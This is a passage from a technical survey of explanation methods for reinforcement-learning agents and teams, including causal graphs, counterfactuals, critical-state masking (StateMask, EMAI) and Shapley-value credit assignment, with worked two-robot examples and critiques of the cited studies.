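*Explainable Reinforcement Learning Through a Causal Lens* (Madumal, Miller and colleagues, 2019) explains an action by the chain of effects that leads from it to a reward. A person first draws a graph of the variables that matter. For an agent playing a simplified version of StarCraft II, the graph has nine state variables and four actions. Building a supply depot, for example, increases the number of depots, which affects the number of army units, which affects how many enemy units and buildings the agent destroys. Each arrow is labelled with an action. While the agent trains, the method fits a regression for each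 arrow that predicts the variable at the arrow's end from the variables that feed into it.

To answer "why this action?", the method follows the arrows from the action to the rewards and reports only the beginning and end of the chain. To answer "why not that one?", it also computes the values the variables would have if the other action were the right choice, and reports how they differ from the actual values. In one example, a user asks why the agent built a supply depot and not barracks. The agent has one depot, and barracks would be the right choice if it had three. The answer is therefore that the agent is increasing its number of depots in order to destroy more units and buildings.

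The three-depot situation is a counterfactual state, a changed version of the present state in which the agent would have acted differently. One can find such a state more directly by looking for the smallest change to the observation that makes the policy switch actions, and can then check the result by running the policy. Madumal and colleagues derive theirs from the graph and the regressions, so the real agent might still not build barracks with three depots. Narayanan, Lage and Doshi-Velez (2022) point out in *(When) Are Contrastive Explanations of Reinforcement Learning Helpful?* that a counterfactual changes the causes, whereas a contrast compares outcomes. The user can't learn from "It would have built barracks if it had had three depots" what the agent would have lost by building barracks now.

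In a team, the counterfactual state may involve something the agent cannot see. For example, if robot A should lift only when robot B lifts more than 40% of the time, reversing A's choice requires a change in B's policy. No edit to A's camera image can represent that change unless the image contains some sign of what B will do.

Madumal and colleagues tested whether the graph describes the agent by using it to predict the agent's next action in six environments. In StarCraft II, the simplest regression was right 94.7% of the time. In BipedalWalker, where actions are continuous, no version exceeded 57%. Explanations from such a graph deserve suspicion because the graph often can't predict the agent's next action.

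They then ran a study with 120 people, divided evenly among four kinds of explanation. Participants watched clips of the StarCraft agent, asked why and why-not questions, and then predicted its next action in eight new clips. A correct prediction earned 2 points and "I don't know" earned 1.

| Explanation | Mean score out of 16 |
|---|---|
| Causal | 10.90 |
| Causal, with more detailed actions | 10.20 |
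| Relevant variables only | 8.97 |
| None | 8.53 |

The causal explanations did significantly better than no explanation (p = 0.006) and than the list of relevant variables (p = 0.034). The more detailed version didn't differ significantly from either. Someone who answered "I don't know" every time would have scored 8, so people without explanations had learned very little from watching. Although the causal explanations improved predictions, neither trust nor people's ratings of their own understanding of the agent differed significantly between the groups. This matters because many studies rely on such ratings of understanding.

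The method needs a person to supply the graph. In a game with an opponent, the regressions also reflect how the opponent plays, because that affects results such as the number of enemy units destroyed. Madumal and colleagues recorded their agent against the game's built-in player, so the same arrows in the graph could be wrong against a different opponent.

### When a contrast helps

People often explain things by contrast, and Narayanan and colleagues tested whether contrast makes explanations of a whole policy easier to follow. Participants saw a maze and a decision tree and had to predict where a player would move. In the complete version, every branch of the tree ended in an action. In the contrastive version, some branches ended in "same as Alice", where Alice was a player whose simple rule the participants had memorized. Small trees had four or five endings, and large ones had nine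 or ten.

The complete trees were faster to use when both trees were large (p < 0.001) and when only the contrastive tree was large (p = 0.004). They were also faster when both were small, but the difference narrowly missed significance. The contrastive tree gave no significant advantage even when it was the smaller one. Accuracy didn't differ significantly in any condition. The contrastive trees were probably slower to use because people had to keep Alice's rule in mind, although the study didn't test this.

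The researchers recruited 87 people and excluded 36 who failed the practice questions, so the results describe people who are fairly comfortable with decision trees. The policies were randomly generated rules, not trained agents. More importantly, the study isn't evidence against the reward charts above, because those charts show the user both sides of the comparison and leave nothing to memorize. Narayanan and colleagues also cite an experiment in which showing people where two agents disagreed helped them choose the better agent. A contrast seems most useful when the user's task is to make a comparison.

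### If A had acted otherwise, what would B have done?

To work out what would have happened if a single agent had acted differently, one only has to predict how the environment would have responded. If there are other agents, one also has to decide whether to assume that they repeat their original actions or react to the change.

In the original two-robot example this makes no difference, because the robots choose at the same time without seeing each other. If A lifted and B waited, the team got 0, and A would have earned 4 at the fire. Lifting was worth 9 in advance because the action value averages over B's possible choices, but the counterfactual takes B's actual choice as given.

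Now suppose A moves first and B sees A's move before acting. B always waits if A goes to the fire, and lifts nine times in ten if A goes to the obstacle. In one recorded round, A went to the fire, B waited, and the team got 4. We can then ask what would have happened if A had gone to the obstacle.

If B's action stays as recorded, A lifts alone and the team gets 0, which is 4 less than before. If B reacts, the team can expect 9, which is 5 more. Whether A's change of action helps or hurts the team therefore depends on whether B is assumed to react.

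The right answer depends on why the user is asking. A user deciding how A should behave next time needs an answer that includes B's reaction, because B will react then too. If the user wants to know whether A's contribution would have helped without further help, B's action should be held fixed. This is sometimes impossible. If B's recorded action was to pick up a box, and in the alternative A has already taken that box, B cannot repeat the action.

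This choice is implicit in the single-agent methods. When the other agents are part of the environment, action values and simulations include their reactions at every later step. A reward chart for A therefore counts the effects of B's responses as results of A's action.

### Measuring how much of an effect passes through others

*Agent-Specific Effects* (Triantafyllou, Sukovic and colleagues, 2023) separates out the part of an action's effect that comes from how other agents react to it. The main example is a simulated patient with sepsis. In each round, an AI recommends one of eight treatments, and a clinician either accepts or overrides it. Suppose the patient died and a different recommendation would probably have prevented this. The other treatment may have been better, or it may have been no better but have prompted the clinician to step in with something that worked. An explanation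 of the AI's mistake should distinguish these two cases.

Their measure compares three versions of events. In the first, the AI makes the other recommendation and everyone reacts to it. The second is what really happened. In the third, the AI makes its original recommendation and later acts as it did in the second version, but the clinician behaves as in the first. The difference in outcome between the third and second versions is the part of the effect that passes through the clinician. Any group of agents can take the clinician's place in this comparison.

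Triantafyllou and colleagues generated treatments that failed and collected 9,197 alternative actions, by the AI or the clinician, that would have raised the chance of success by at least 0.8. They varied the clinician's trust in the AI on a scale from 0 to 1. Even at a trust level of 0.6, an effect of more than 0.75 passed through the clinician for close to 40% of the AI's alternative actions. The effect through the clinician fell to zero when the clinician accepted everything the AI chose, as it should. An older measure, which follows paths through a causal graph, could still attribute a positive effect to the clinician in that case.

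*Counterfactual Effect Decomposition in Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making* (Triantafyllou, Sukovic and colleagues, 2024) divides the total effect of an action into a part that passes through agents' later actions and a part that passes through the state of the environment. The two-robot round illustrates this division.

| Where A is | What B does | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|
| Fire | Waits, as recorded | 4 |
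| Fire | Acts as if A had gone to the obstacle | 4 |
| Obstacle | Waits, as recorded | 0 |
| Obstacle | Reacts | 9 |

The total effect is 9 − 4 = 5. Changing only B's behaviour gives 4 − 4 = 0, and changing only A's position gives 0 − 4 = −4. These two don't add up to 5. The paper's theorem replaces the second with a reverse effect. Start from the last row, where both have changed, and put A back at the fire while B still behaves as it did in that row. The reward changes by 4 − 9 = −5. The theorem then states that

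$$\text{total effect} = \text{effect through agents} - \text{reverse effect through the state}$$

which here is 5 = 0 − (−5).

The sum is right, but the division is debatable. It gives B's reaction no credit, although A's move would have lost the team 4 without it. Starting with A's move (−4) and then adding B's reaction (+9) is equally correct and also gives 5. The gain comes from lifting together, but the theorem's order of steps attributes all of it to the environment.

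This matters because Triantafyllou and colleagues suggest using the percentages to assign blame. In their example, a failed treatment would have had an estimated 82% chance of success if the clinician had overridden the AI at step 10. They attribute 45.6% of this effect to how the AI and the clinician would then have acted, and 54.4% to the patient's state. They argue that if the clinician couldn't be expected to foresee the AI's responses, the clinician should bear 73.5% of the blame. This figure depends on the order of the formula's steps, so a hospital shouldn't rely on it without checking the other order.

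The method uses Shapley values to divide the agents' part of the effect among individual agents, because these values add up to the joint effect by construction. Effects measured for one agent at a time don't, and in the sepsis tests the discrepancy reached 95%.

A second experiment shows a different limit of the method, which always gives a score of zero to an agent that influences a team only by giving instructions, however much the others depend on it. In the experiment, a language model acting as planner instructed two trained agents to collect and deliver objects. When the experimenters forced one agent to pick up a green object instead of a pink one, the planner sent that agent to a different delivery point. The planner still scored zero because it can't affect the environment directly, and the method replaces the agents' movements themselves, so the planner's instructions no longer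 make any difference.

### What no amount of data can settle

Counterfactuals about a particular round have a further problem. Suppose B lifts half the time wherever A goes, and in one round A went to the fire and B waited. It is unclear what the team would have earned in that round if A had gone to the obstacle and B had been free to react.

B might toss one coin and ignore A. The coin came up "wait", so B would have waited at the obstacle too, and the team would have got 0. B might instead toss a separate coin for each place, and then the expected reward is 5. Or B might use one coin but read it in opposite ways at the two places, so that "wait" at the fire means "lift" at the obstacle, and the team would have got 10. All three versions of B produce the same records. Sending A to each place at random wouldn't distinguish them, because A is never in both places in the same round.

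In causal inference terms, the quantity is not identifiable, meaning that models that match on all the data can give different answers. In *Agent-Specific Effects*, Triantafyllou and colleagues prove that even the average version of their measure, which isn't tied to a particular round, is unidentifiable when the outcome comes more than one step after the action.

They avoid this problem by assuming noise monotonicity, which means that, under a fixed ranking of B's possible actions, a higher random draw never leads to a lower-ranked action, wherever A is. This selects the robot with one coin that ignores A, so the answer is 0. They also assume that the random draws behind different events are independent. Under these assumptions, they can compute the measure for a particular round from the observed probabilities.

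The researchers also prove that some model satisfying noise monotonicity fits any given game and joint policy, so data can't refute noise monotonicity. With more than two actions, the answer can also depend on the ranking, which the analyst has to choose. In a test with six agents moving through a graph, where the true values were known, a wrong ranking could cause large errors. In the sepsis simulator, the overall trends stayed much the same under five other randomly chosen sets of rankings. But the trends are averages over many actions, so they could be stable even if the explanation of a single decision is wrong.

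An analyst who runs the simulator can always get an answer by replaying a round with the same random numbers. But the answer depends on how the program turns random numbers into actions, which, like B's coin, can't be observed in the agents' behaviour. Triantafyllou and colleagues suggest that an analyst could report bounds instead of a single value. For the robot that lifts half the time, the bounds on what the team would have earned are 0 and 10, which don't exclude any possible outcome.

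## Finding the moments and the agents that decided the outcome

The explanations in the previous section start from an action that somebody has already picked. An episode, one run of the task from start to finish, can contain thousands of actions, many of which don't affect the result. In Pong, for example, the agent can move its paddle freely while the ball flies towards the opponent. Several methods search for the few moments that did matter. When there is more than one agent, these methods must also identify whose action mattered at each moment.

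### Ranking moments by what is at stake

Amir and Amir (2018), in *HIGHLIGHTS*, built the equivalent of a sports highlights reel. Their program runs a trained agent in simulation and keeps short clips of its most important states. A state's importance is the gap between its best and worst action values:

$$I(s) = \max_a Q^{\pi}(s,a) - \min_a Q^{\pi}(s,a)$$

The program keeps a list of five clips. When the agent reaches a state that scores higher than the lowest-scoring state on the list, a clip of the new state replaces the clip of the old one. Each clip lasts 40 steps and ends 10 steps after the important state, so viewers can see how the agent got there and what it did next. After adding a clip, the program ignores the next 50 states so that clips don't overlap.

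The top five states may be nearly identical, for example, five narrow escapes from a ghost. A variant called HIGHLIGHTS-DIV therefore compares each new state only with the most similar state on the list. A less important but different situation can then stay on the list.

Amir and Amir tested the clips with three Ms. Pac-Man agents, trained for 200, 400 and 2,000 episodes. Forty people watched clips of two agents at a time and chose the one they would like to play on their behalf, earning a 10-cent bonus if they picked the better agent. The odds of a correct choice were 12.09 times as high with HIGHLIGHTS as with clips from the start of play, and 2.38 times as high as with random clips. The advantage over random clips was significant only when people compared the 400-episode and 2,000-episode agents. In a second experiment with 48 people, HIGHLIGHTS-DIV improved significantly on the basic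 version only for the two weakest agents, which were the hardest pair to tell apart.

People's confidence was a poor guide to their accuracy. In the first experiment, they judged the 400-episode and 2,000-episode agents more accurately with HIGHLIGHTS than with random clips, but they were no more confident. Amir and Amir suspect that viewers of a short summary don't know what it leaves out.

HIGHLIGHTS is still a common baseline, for example in the user study in *From Actions to Words* (2025), but the HIGHLIGHTS formula for importance is open to dispute. *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents* instead uses the gap in value between the best and second-best actions. Another option is the gap between the best action and the average. The table compares the three formulas for a robot with three possible actions.

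| Situation | Action values | Best minus worst | Best minus second best | Best minus average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two safe paths and a cliff | 10, 10, −50 | 60 | 0 | 20 |
| One fast route and two slow ones | 10, 4, 4 | 6 | 6 | 4 |
| Three similar routes | 10, 10, 9 | 1 | 0 | 0.3 |

The original formula ranks the cliff far higher, although a competent robot would never go over it. Amir and Amir raise this problem themselves, noting that an agent with many possible actions will nearly always have a terrible one available. The cliff has no effect on the gap between the best and second-best actions. Using that gap seems right if the user wants to see difficult decisions, but wrong if the user wants to know where a malfunction would be dangerous.

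A high score also doesn't mean that the agent did something clever. *Local Explanations for Reinforcement Learning* (2022) points out that states that are important in this sense aren't necessarily ones an agent should aim for. In its Pac-Man scenarios about eating, the formula picked states next to the food, where the agent only had to take the last step. Because the scores come from the agent's own action values, a badly trained agent may give a dangerous state a low score, and its summary would then omit the moments a user most needs to see.

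In a team, the same moment can be more important for one agent than for another. Suppose robot A from the earlier example always lifts and robot B lifts nine times in ten. A's two options are worth 9 and 4, a gap of 5. B's options are worth 10 and 0, because A is already lifting, so the gap is 10. If B lifted only four times in ten, both of A's options would be worth 4. The moment would then no longer appear in A's clips, although the team would still get 10 or nothing depending on B. A central controller's joint actions are worth 10, 4, 4 and 0. The gap is again 10, but it doesn't show which robot the result depended on.

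### Learning which steps predict the result

Analysts often have no access to action values. *EDGE* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2021) needs only the states, actions and final rewards of past episodes. It fits a model that predicts the final reward, and a person can read from the model how much each step contributed to the prediction.

1. A recurrent network turns each step into a vector that reflects the episode so far.
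2. A Gaussian process, a statistical model in which similar inputs tend to have similar outputs, turns these vectors into one number $f_t$ per step. It takes into account how similar the steps are and how similar the whole episodes are.
3. A linear regression predicts the final reward $y$ from these numbers.

$$y = \sum_t w_t f_t + \epsilon$$

Here $\epsilon$ is noise, and the weight $w_t$ is the importance of step $t$. If the result is a win or a loss, a classifier replaces the regression. Guo and colleagues report that EDGE had higher fidelity than alternative methods in three games.

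In the basic version, the weights are the same for every episode. Step 30 gets the same weight whether the agent was dodging an opponent or waiting for the game to restart. To explain a particular episode, Guo and colleagues add the steps that correlate strongly with the globally important ones. They also describe a version in which a small network computes new weights for each episode.

Even with suitable weights, a step can predict the result without influencing it. In Pong, once the ball is behind the paddle, the agent will lose the point whatever it does. That frame predicts the result very well, but a user who wants to know which decision lost the point needs an earlier one.

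*Learning to Identify Critical States for Reinforcement Learning from Videos* (2023) applies a similar idea to video. A network learns to predict the reward from the recording, and masking parts of the input then shows which states the prediction depends on. The method has the same weakness as EDGE, because masking a frame changes the predictor's input but not the game.

### Randomizing the actions that don't matter

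Cheng, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *StateMask*, change the game itself. They leave the trained agent's policy fixed and train a second policy, the mask. At each step, the mask either lets the agent act normally or replaces its action with a random one. The mask learns to do this without changing the agent's expected total reward, which means making

$$\lvert \eta(\text{masked agent}) - \eta(\text{agent}) \rvert$$

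as small as possible, where $\eta$ is the expected total reward. A bonus encourages it to randomize more steps. The steps at which the mask leaves the agent alone are the critical ones, and since the mask gives a probability of randomizing at each step, one can also rank them.

StateMask is designed so that each update to the mask leaves the masked agent's reward no farther from the original agent's reward than before. If the original agent earns 10 and the masked agent earns 8, the masked agent's new reward should land between 8 and 12. Without this limit, pushing the reward up when it is too low and down when it is too high might overshoot in both directions and never settle. The researchers' proof covers an exact version of the rule, while their program uses approximations. In practice, the gap between the two rewards shrank steadily during training in all ten games they tried.

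Masking changed the reward by 5.17% on average and by at most 14.98%, in the card game DouDizhu. These figures don't show that the masks rank the steps correctly, because the researchers set the weight of the bonus to zero in five of the games. Without a bonus, a mask that never randomizes anything would achieve the goal perfectly.

To test the ranking, Cheng and colleagues took the steps that a method rated most critical and found the longest unbroken run among them. They replayed the episode up to that run, made the agent act randomly for its duration, and then let the agent finish normally. The score is

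$$\log \frac{|d|}{d_{\max}} - \log \frac{l}{L}$$

where $d$ is the change in reward, $d_{\max}$ the largest possible change, $l$ the length of the run and $L$ the length of the episode. If random actions over a tenth of the episode cost half of the possible reward, for example, the score is log 5, or about 1.6. StateMask scored higher in all ten games than EDGE and two methods based on the agent's values.

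This test favours StateMask because it measures the effect of random actions, which StateMask is trained to predict. As a more independent check, Cheng and colleagues restarted training from the critical moments that each method had found. In six games, restarting from StateMask's moments raised the agent's win rate by 0.47 to 2.47 percentage points. Every other method produced smaller gains, but all the gains were small.

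The researchers also showed 41 people videos of a simulated penalty shootout in which each method highlighted critical moments. When the agent was nearly optimal, 71% said StateMask's highlights best matched their intuition, and 59% said so for a weaker agent. The question measured agreement with intuition, so the answers don't establish which highlights were correct.

### Critical moments against an opponent

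Most of the ten games have an opponent. Cheng and colleagues treat opponents as part of the environment, with fixed policies, and train a mask for just one player. In board games, the player being explained would receive no final reward if the game ended on the opponent's move, so the program gives that player the result of the game as its final reward.

Many of the highlighted moments make sense. In one game of Connect 4, where players drop stones into a grid to line up four, the mask marked the winner's opening move and last two moves as critical. Opening in the centre column is a known advantage. In a StarCraft II game, the critical steps came early, when the agent was collecting resources and constructing buildings. The final attack on the enemy base was unimportant because the enemy army was already gone and the agent's units attack automatically.

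These judgments depend on the opponent. A random move in Connect 4 keeps the agent from winning only if the opponent can exploit it, so the same move would probably look less critical against a beginner.

With or without an opponent, StateMask may also miss critical states whose effects offset each other, as Cheng and colleagues acknowledge. Suppose an agent makes a good move at step 3 and a bad one at step 7. Randomizing the good move lowers the total reward by 5 on average, and randomizing the bad one raises it by 5. The mask can randomize both without changing the average total, so neither step looks critical. This is a problem for anyone investigating a defeat, because they are looking for the bad move.

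Later work has mostly made the method more efficient. *RICE* (2024) reports much more efficient training than StateMask's, with similar fidelity, and uses the explanations to improve agents whose training has stalled.

### One mask for each agent

Using StateMask to train a separate mask for each agent on a team, while the others act normally, fails when agents can substitute for each other.

Suppose the team earns 10 if at least one of two robots presses a button, and both always press it. A random action presses the button half the time. Randomizing one robot's actions doesn't lower the reward, because the other robot still presses. Two masks trained separately would therefore both randomize. Then, a quarter of the time, neither robot would press the button, and the expected reward would fall to 7.5.

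Chen, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Individual Agent Importance in Multi-Agent System via Counterfactual Reasoning*, address this by training the masks as a team. Their method, EMAI, gives every agent its own masking policy, which sees what that agent sees and decides at each step whether to randomize its action. The goal is again to keep the reward close to what the team earned before, an amount that the researchers estimate from 500 runs. The masks also receive a bonus at each step,

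$$R^m = \beta \sum_{i=1}^{n} a^m_i$$

where $a^m_i$ is 1 if agent $i$ is masked and 0 otherwise, and $\beta$ sets the size of the bonus. The less likely an agent is to be masked, the more important it is at that moment.

The best choice for each mask depends on the other masks' choices and on effects that appear only many steps later. But a single policy choosing for all $n$ agents would have $2^n$ combinations to pick from at every step, which is more than 134 million in a StarCraft task with 27 agents. EMAI therefore uses value decomposition. During training, a shared critic combines the masks' separate values into an estimate of the whole team's reward plus the bonus. The critic's weights can't be negative, so combining each mask's highest-valued option gives the combination with the highest estimate.

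The button example shows what joint training can and can't fix. The table omits a further penalty that EMAI applies when the reward differs from the original.

| Masked | Expected reward | With a bonus of 1 each | With a bonus of 3 each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither robot | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| One robot | 10 | 11 | 13 |
| Both robots | 7.5 | 9.5 | 13.5 |

With the smaller bonus, the best choice is to mask only one robot. This preserves the reward, but the objective doesn't determine which robot to mask, so one of two identical robots will look critical and the other dispensable. With the larger bonus, both will look dispensable, even though the team needs at least one of them. Shapley values would give the two robots equal scores.

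The critic also can't represent the middle column exactly. Masking A is a good idea only if B isn't masked, but non-negative weights force A's better option to stay the same whatever B does. The critic may still choose a good combination. Chen and colleagues note that the values could be combined in other ways, and some of these don't have this restriction.

### How well the joint masks work

Chen and colleagues tested EMAI on seven tasks: three StarCraft battles, two football scenarios and two tasks in which particles move to landmarks. They compared it with three other ways of picking the most important agent at each step. The first trained StateMask separately for each agent, the second used the values that value decomposition assigns to individual agents, and the third used gradients of the policies' outputs.

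At each step, the fidelity test randomizes the action of the agent that a method rates most important. The score is the resulting change in reward divided by the change when the agent is chosen at random. A score below 1 is worse than guessing. EMAI had the highest score in every task, beating the baselines by 11% to 118%. In the battle with 27 agents, the baselines scored close to 1 or lower.

As with StateMask, the test uses the same kind of intervention as the training. In a separate experiment, the researchers tried to improve the teams' play. They recorded what important agents did in high-reward episodes. Later, when the most important agent at some step saw something similar but chose a different action, the researchers replaced that action with the recorded one. The table gives the average change in the team's reward per episode.

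| Task | Best baseline | EMAI |
|---|---|---|
| StarCraft, nine mixed units | +0.37 | +0.75 |
| StarCraft, eight marines | +0.71 | +0.92 |
| StarCraft, 27 marines against 30 | +0.90 | +1.11 |
| Football, counterattack | +0.07 | +1.44 |
| Football, three against one and a keeper | +0.03 | +0.33 |
| Particles, no communication | +10.56 | +12.57 |
| Particles, with communication | +0.24 | +0.72 |

EMAI did best throughout, and this is better evidence that it finds useful places to intervene than the fidelity scores are. But the results varied so much that the standard deviation was larger than the gain for the second football task and the particle task with communication. Someone who wants to make a team fail can also use these rankings, and EMAI's were more effective for this than the baselines'.

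In a replay of the battle of 27 against 30, EMAI marked the units on the flanks, which were spreading out to half surround the enemy. A viewer who only watched which units were shooting or taking damage could easily miss this. In a replay of a football counterattack, it marked the player carrying the ball, then the one running to receive the pass, and finally the one who scored. Of 36 people who compared the methods' markings, 75% thought EMAI's were closer to human intuition, and 58% found them helpful for spotting flaws in the strategy.

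*MAGIC-MASK* also extends StateMask to several agents, but has the agents share information about masked states with each other.

### Important compared with what?

All of these masks measure importance by comparing an action with a random one, and other comparisons can give quite different results. Suppose B is lifting the obstacle and A has six possible actions. Lifting earns the team 10, putting out the fire earns 4, and the other four actions earn nothing.

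| What replaces A's lift | Expected reward | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| The next best action | 4 | 6 |
| A random choice from all six actions | 2.3 | 7.7 |
| A random choice from the other five | 0.8 | 9.2 |

StateMask excludes the agent's own action from the random choice, as in the last row, whereas EMAI draws from all the actions. If we gave A another ten useless actions, both random baselines would make its lift look more important, although A's decision would be the same. Amir and Amir found the same problem in their own formula.

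Random actions are a reasonable model of a broken robot but a poor model of a competent replacement that is slightly worse. To help a manager decide where to put the best robot, the analyst should instead substitute the weaker robot's policy and measure the loss directly.

Random actions also affect the rest of the team. If A moves erratically, B may face situations it never met in training and make mistakes of its own. The measured loss would then include the effect of B's mistakes, and A would look more important than its own work justifies. A backup agent, on the other hand, will look unimportant as long as nothing goes wrong with the others, because randomizing its actions then causes no loss.

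### Tracing a failure to where it began

The most important agent at the moment of failure may not be the one that caused it. Suppose B tells A at step 10 that the path is clear when it isn't, and A drives into an obstacle at step 14. A monitor that looks for unusual movements or a sudden drop in expected reward will flag A first, because B's message looked like any other and the damage became visible only when A acted on it. A mask would probably also mark A's last steps as critical, because a random turn there might have avoided the crash.

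To find the origin, one can replay the episode and correct one action at a time. There is no crash if B sends the right message at step 10, if A stops at step 14, or if A takes another route at step 2. Choosing the earliest correction that works would mean blaming A for its route, even though that route was a sensible choice at the time.

The analyst therefore needs a standard for what each agent should have done given what it had observed. By that standard, A was right to trust the message, and the failure began with B. But if B's camera had shown a clear path, B's message was also reasonable and the fault lies in the camera, so a method that can only name agents will give the wrong answer.

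The same question arises in teams of language-model agents, for example when one agent passes a wrong figure to another that writes the final report. The messages are in ordinary language, so a person or another model can read the log and name the agent at fault. Their answer is a hypothesis until someone corrects the message and reruns the remaining steps. Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so one successful rerun could be luck. The analyst has to compare success rates over many reruns, with and without the correction.

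## Dividing a team's reward among its members

When two robots lift an obstacle together and the team gets a reward of 10, a user may want to know how much of it each robot earned. Masks can't show this, because the losses they measure need not add up to the reward. The usual tool for dividing a joint reward is the Shapley value, which Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953 for games in which players cooperate. The players can be the agents in a team or the features that a single agent observes.

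### Averaging over joining orders

The calculation starts from a function $v$ that gives the reward $v(C)$ of every possible group, or coalition, $C$ of players. Suppose the players join one at a time, and credit each with the change in reward when it joins. A player's Shapley value is its average credit over all possible joining orders. For a set $N$ of $n$ players,

$$\phi_i(v) = \sum_{C \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|C|!\,(n-|C|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl[v(C \cup \{i\}) - v(C)\bigr]$$

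The difference in brackets is what player $i$ adds to coalition $C$. The fraction is the share of joining orders in which exactly the members of $C$ come before $i$.

Suppose that both robots in the lifting example always lift, and that a robot outside the coalition waits. Whichever robot joins first adds nothing, and the second adds 10, so each robot's value, averaged over the two orders, is 5. A simpler method scores each robot by how much the team loses when that robot is removed. The team loses 10 whichever robot waits, so the scores add up to 20, twice what the team earned. In the button example from the previous section, where one robot is enough, the scores add up to 0.

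| Task | One robot alone | Both robots | Removal score of each | Shapley value of each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lifting, which needs both | 0 | 10 | 10 | 5 |
| The button, which needs one | 10 | 10 | 0 | 5 |

The Shapley values add up to 10 in each row, but they are the same in both rows, so they don't show whether the team can spare a robot. Someone deciding whether to send a robot for repair should look at the removal score.

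Shapley proved that only this rule meets four requirements. The values add up to the full team's reward minus the reward of the empty coalition (efficiency). Two players that add the same amount to every coalition get the same value (symmetry). A player that adds nothing to any coalition gets zero (nullity). If one adds the rewards of two games to form a combined game, each player's value in it is the sum of its values in the two games (linearity). Nullity does not follow from the other three requirements, although Beechey and colleagues say it does. An equal split satisfies those three and would still give a share to a robot that did nothing.

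The requirements determine how to divide the reward once $v$ is known. Most of the difficulties with Shapley values come from choosing $v$, which they don't specify.

### One agent: the players are features

Beechey, Smith and Şimşek (2023), in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values*, showed how much the choice of $v$ matters even for a single agent. In their framework, SVERL, a coalition is a set of features that the agent can see while the others are hidden. SVERL works out how the agent would act by averaging the agent's policy over the states that match on the visible features, weighted by how often the agent visits them. Earlier studies used the SHAP software, which fills in hidden features as if they were independent and can therefore create impossible observations.

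One can then measure three things for each coalition. The first is behaviour, the probability of the action being explained. The second is performance, the agent's expected total reward if it had to act on the visible features alone. The third is prediction, the average of the agent's value estimates over the states that match those features.

A feature's scores for behaviour and performance can differ. In an example from Beechey and colleagues, a road sign that determines which of two equally good turns an agent takes gets a large score for behaviour and zero for performance.

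Predictions are easier to misread. In one small grid, the best action is always to go north. The expected total reward is 8 from either square in the row farther from the goal and 9 from either square in the nearer row. If both coordinates are hidden, the average prediction is 8.5. Revealing that the agent is in the farther row lowers the prediction to 8, whether or not the column is visible, so the row gets a score of −0.5. But the agent would go north and earn 8 even without seeing the row, so seeing it does not improve the agent's performance.

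Performance scores can be surprising too. In a taxi simulation, the destination got a negative score before the agent had picked up its passenger, because an agent that could see the destination but not the passenger would be more likely to head for the destination too early. The real agent always sees both, so this situation never arises, but a user might wrongly conclude from the score that the agent would do better without knowing the destination.

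Beechey and colleagues computed these values exactly, which is impractical for large problems. *Approximating Shapley Explanations in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) develops approximations intended to make SVERL practical.

### Several agents: the players are agents

For a team, $v(C)$ becomes the expected reward when only the agents in $C$ follow their trained policies. *Collective eXplainable AI* (Heuillet, Couthouis and Díaz-Rodríguez, 2021) estimated the value of agent $i$ by sampling.

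1. Draw a random coalition without agent $i$. To match the weights in the formula, every coalition size should be equally likely.
2. Run an episode with this coalition plus agent $i$, and record the team's reward.
3. Run another episode in which a substitute also takes agent $i$'s actions.
4. Subtract the second reward from the first, repeat all this $M$ times, and average.

This takes $2M$ episodes per agent. With five agents and $M = 1{,}000$, it took about ten hours on a six-core processor.

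In their first experiment, three equally fast predators chased a faster prey. The ranking by Shapley value matched the ranking by number of catches, and the sampled values differed from the exact ones by 5% on average. The rankings also matched when the researchers gave the predators different speeds, with the fastest predator first. These matches are only weak evidence that the values measure contribution, because a good measure should also credit a predator that drives the prey towards a teammate without catching anything itself.

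The second environment, Harvest, is a better test. Six agents collect apples, and a tree stops producing if they strip it. One agent had a Shapley value close to zero, and on video it wandered without harvesting. When the researchers removed it from the map, the team's reward stayed at about 450 and the other agents' Shapley values hardly changed.

Heuillet and colleagues point out that their values are averages over many episodes and can't explain a single episode or action. Ruggeri, Emanuelsson and colleagues (2024), in *Rollout-based Shapley Values for Explainable Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, adapted the procedure to give a value for each state. They start both episodes in each pair from that state with the same random seed, so that chance events in the environment don't obscure the agent's contribution.

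### What an absent agent does instead

Most simulators can't remove an agent, so the analyst has to choose what an "absent" agent does. Heuillet and colleagues tried three substitutes: doing nothing, acting at random, and copying the action of a randomly chosen coalition member. In Harvest, the values with idle agents differed from those with copied actions by 73.1 on average, almost as much as the 75 each agent would get if six agents split 450 equally.

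They recommend replacing a removed agent with one that does nothing. They argue that agents acting at random disrupt the game, for example by stripping trees, and that this lowered the Shapley values. The efficiency requirement rules this explanation out. The values add up to the full team's reward minus the reward with every agent replaced, and the full team's reward doesn't depend on the substitute. If random agents did more harm than idle ones, the average value would be higher with random substitutes. It was lower, so a team of random agents must have earned more than an idle team, probably by picking some apples by accident.

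The comparison can't establish that doing nothing is the best substitute, although Ruggeri and colleagues cite it as empirical evidence for this. The exact Shapley values also depend on the substitute, and there is no other standard to compare them with.

The two-robot examples show how far the choice can move the answer.

| Task | What absent robots do | Value of A | Value of B |
|---|---|---|---|
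| Lifting | Both wait | 5 | 5 |
| Lifting | A puts out the fire, B waits | 1 | 5 |
| The button | Both wait | 5 | 5 |
| The button | Both press half the time | 1.25 | 1.25 |

In the second row, A lifts exactly as before, but its value falls from 5 to 1 because its substitute now does something useful. Both values are correct. A's lifting is worth 5 compared with an idle robot and 1 compared with the job A would otherwise do. *MACIE* (2025) states in its definition that absent agents follow a specified baseline policy. Any report of Shapley values for a team should also state what absent agents are assumed to do.

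Lu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Agents that Matter*, provide evidence that the choice matters in practice, though they studied teams of language-model agents rather than trained policies. They compared assigning credit by removing an agent with assigning it by changing the agent's language model. On one planning benchmark, they scored how evenly each method spread the credit, with 1 meaning equal shares. For teams with a central coordinator, removal scored 0.58 and changing the model scored 0.93. Removing a coordinator can stop the whole team from working, whereas changing its model keeps the role filled.

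They also used the scores to choose which agent's prompt to improve. When they chose by removal scores, the teams completed 44.2% of tasks on average. When they chose by scores that measured the effect of improving a prompt, the average was 48.0% or 49.1%, depending on how they averaged over coalitions. As with masks, the substitute should therefore match the user's decision.

### Avoiding the exponential cost

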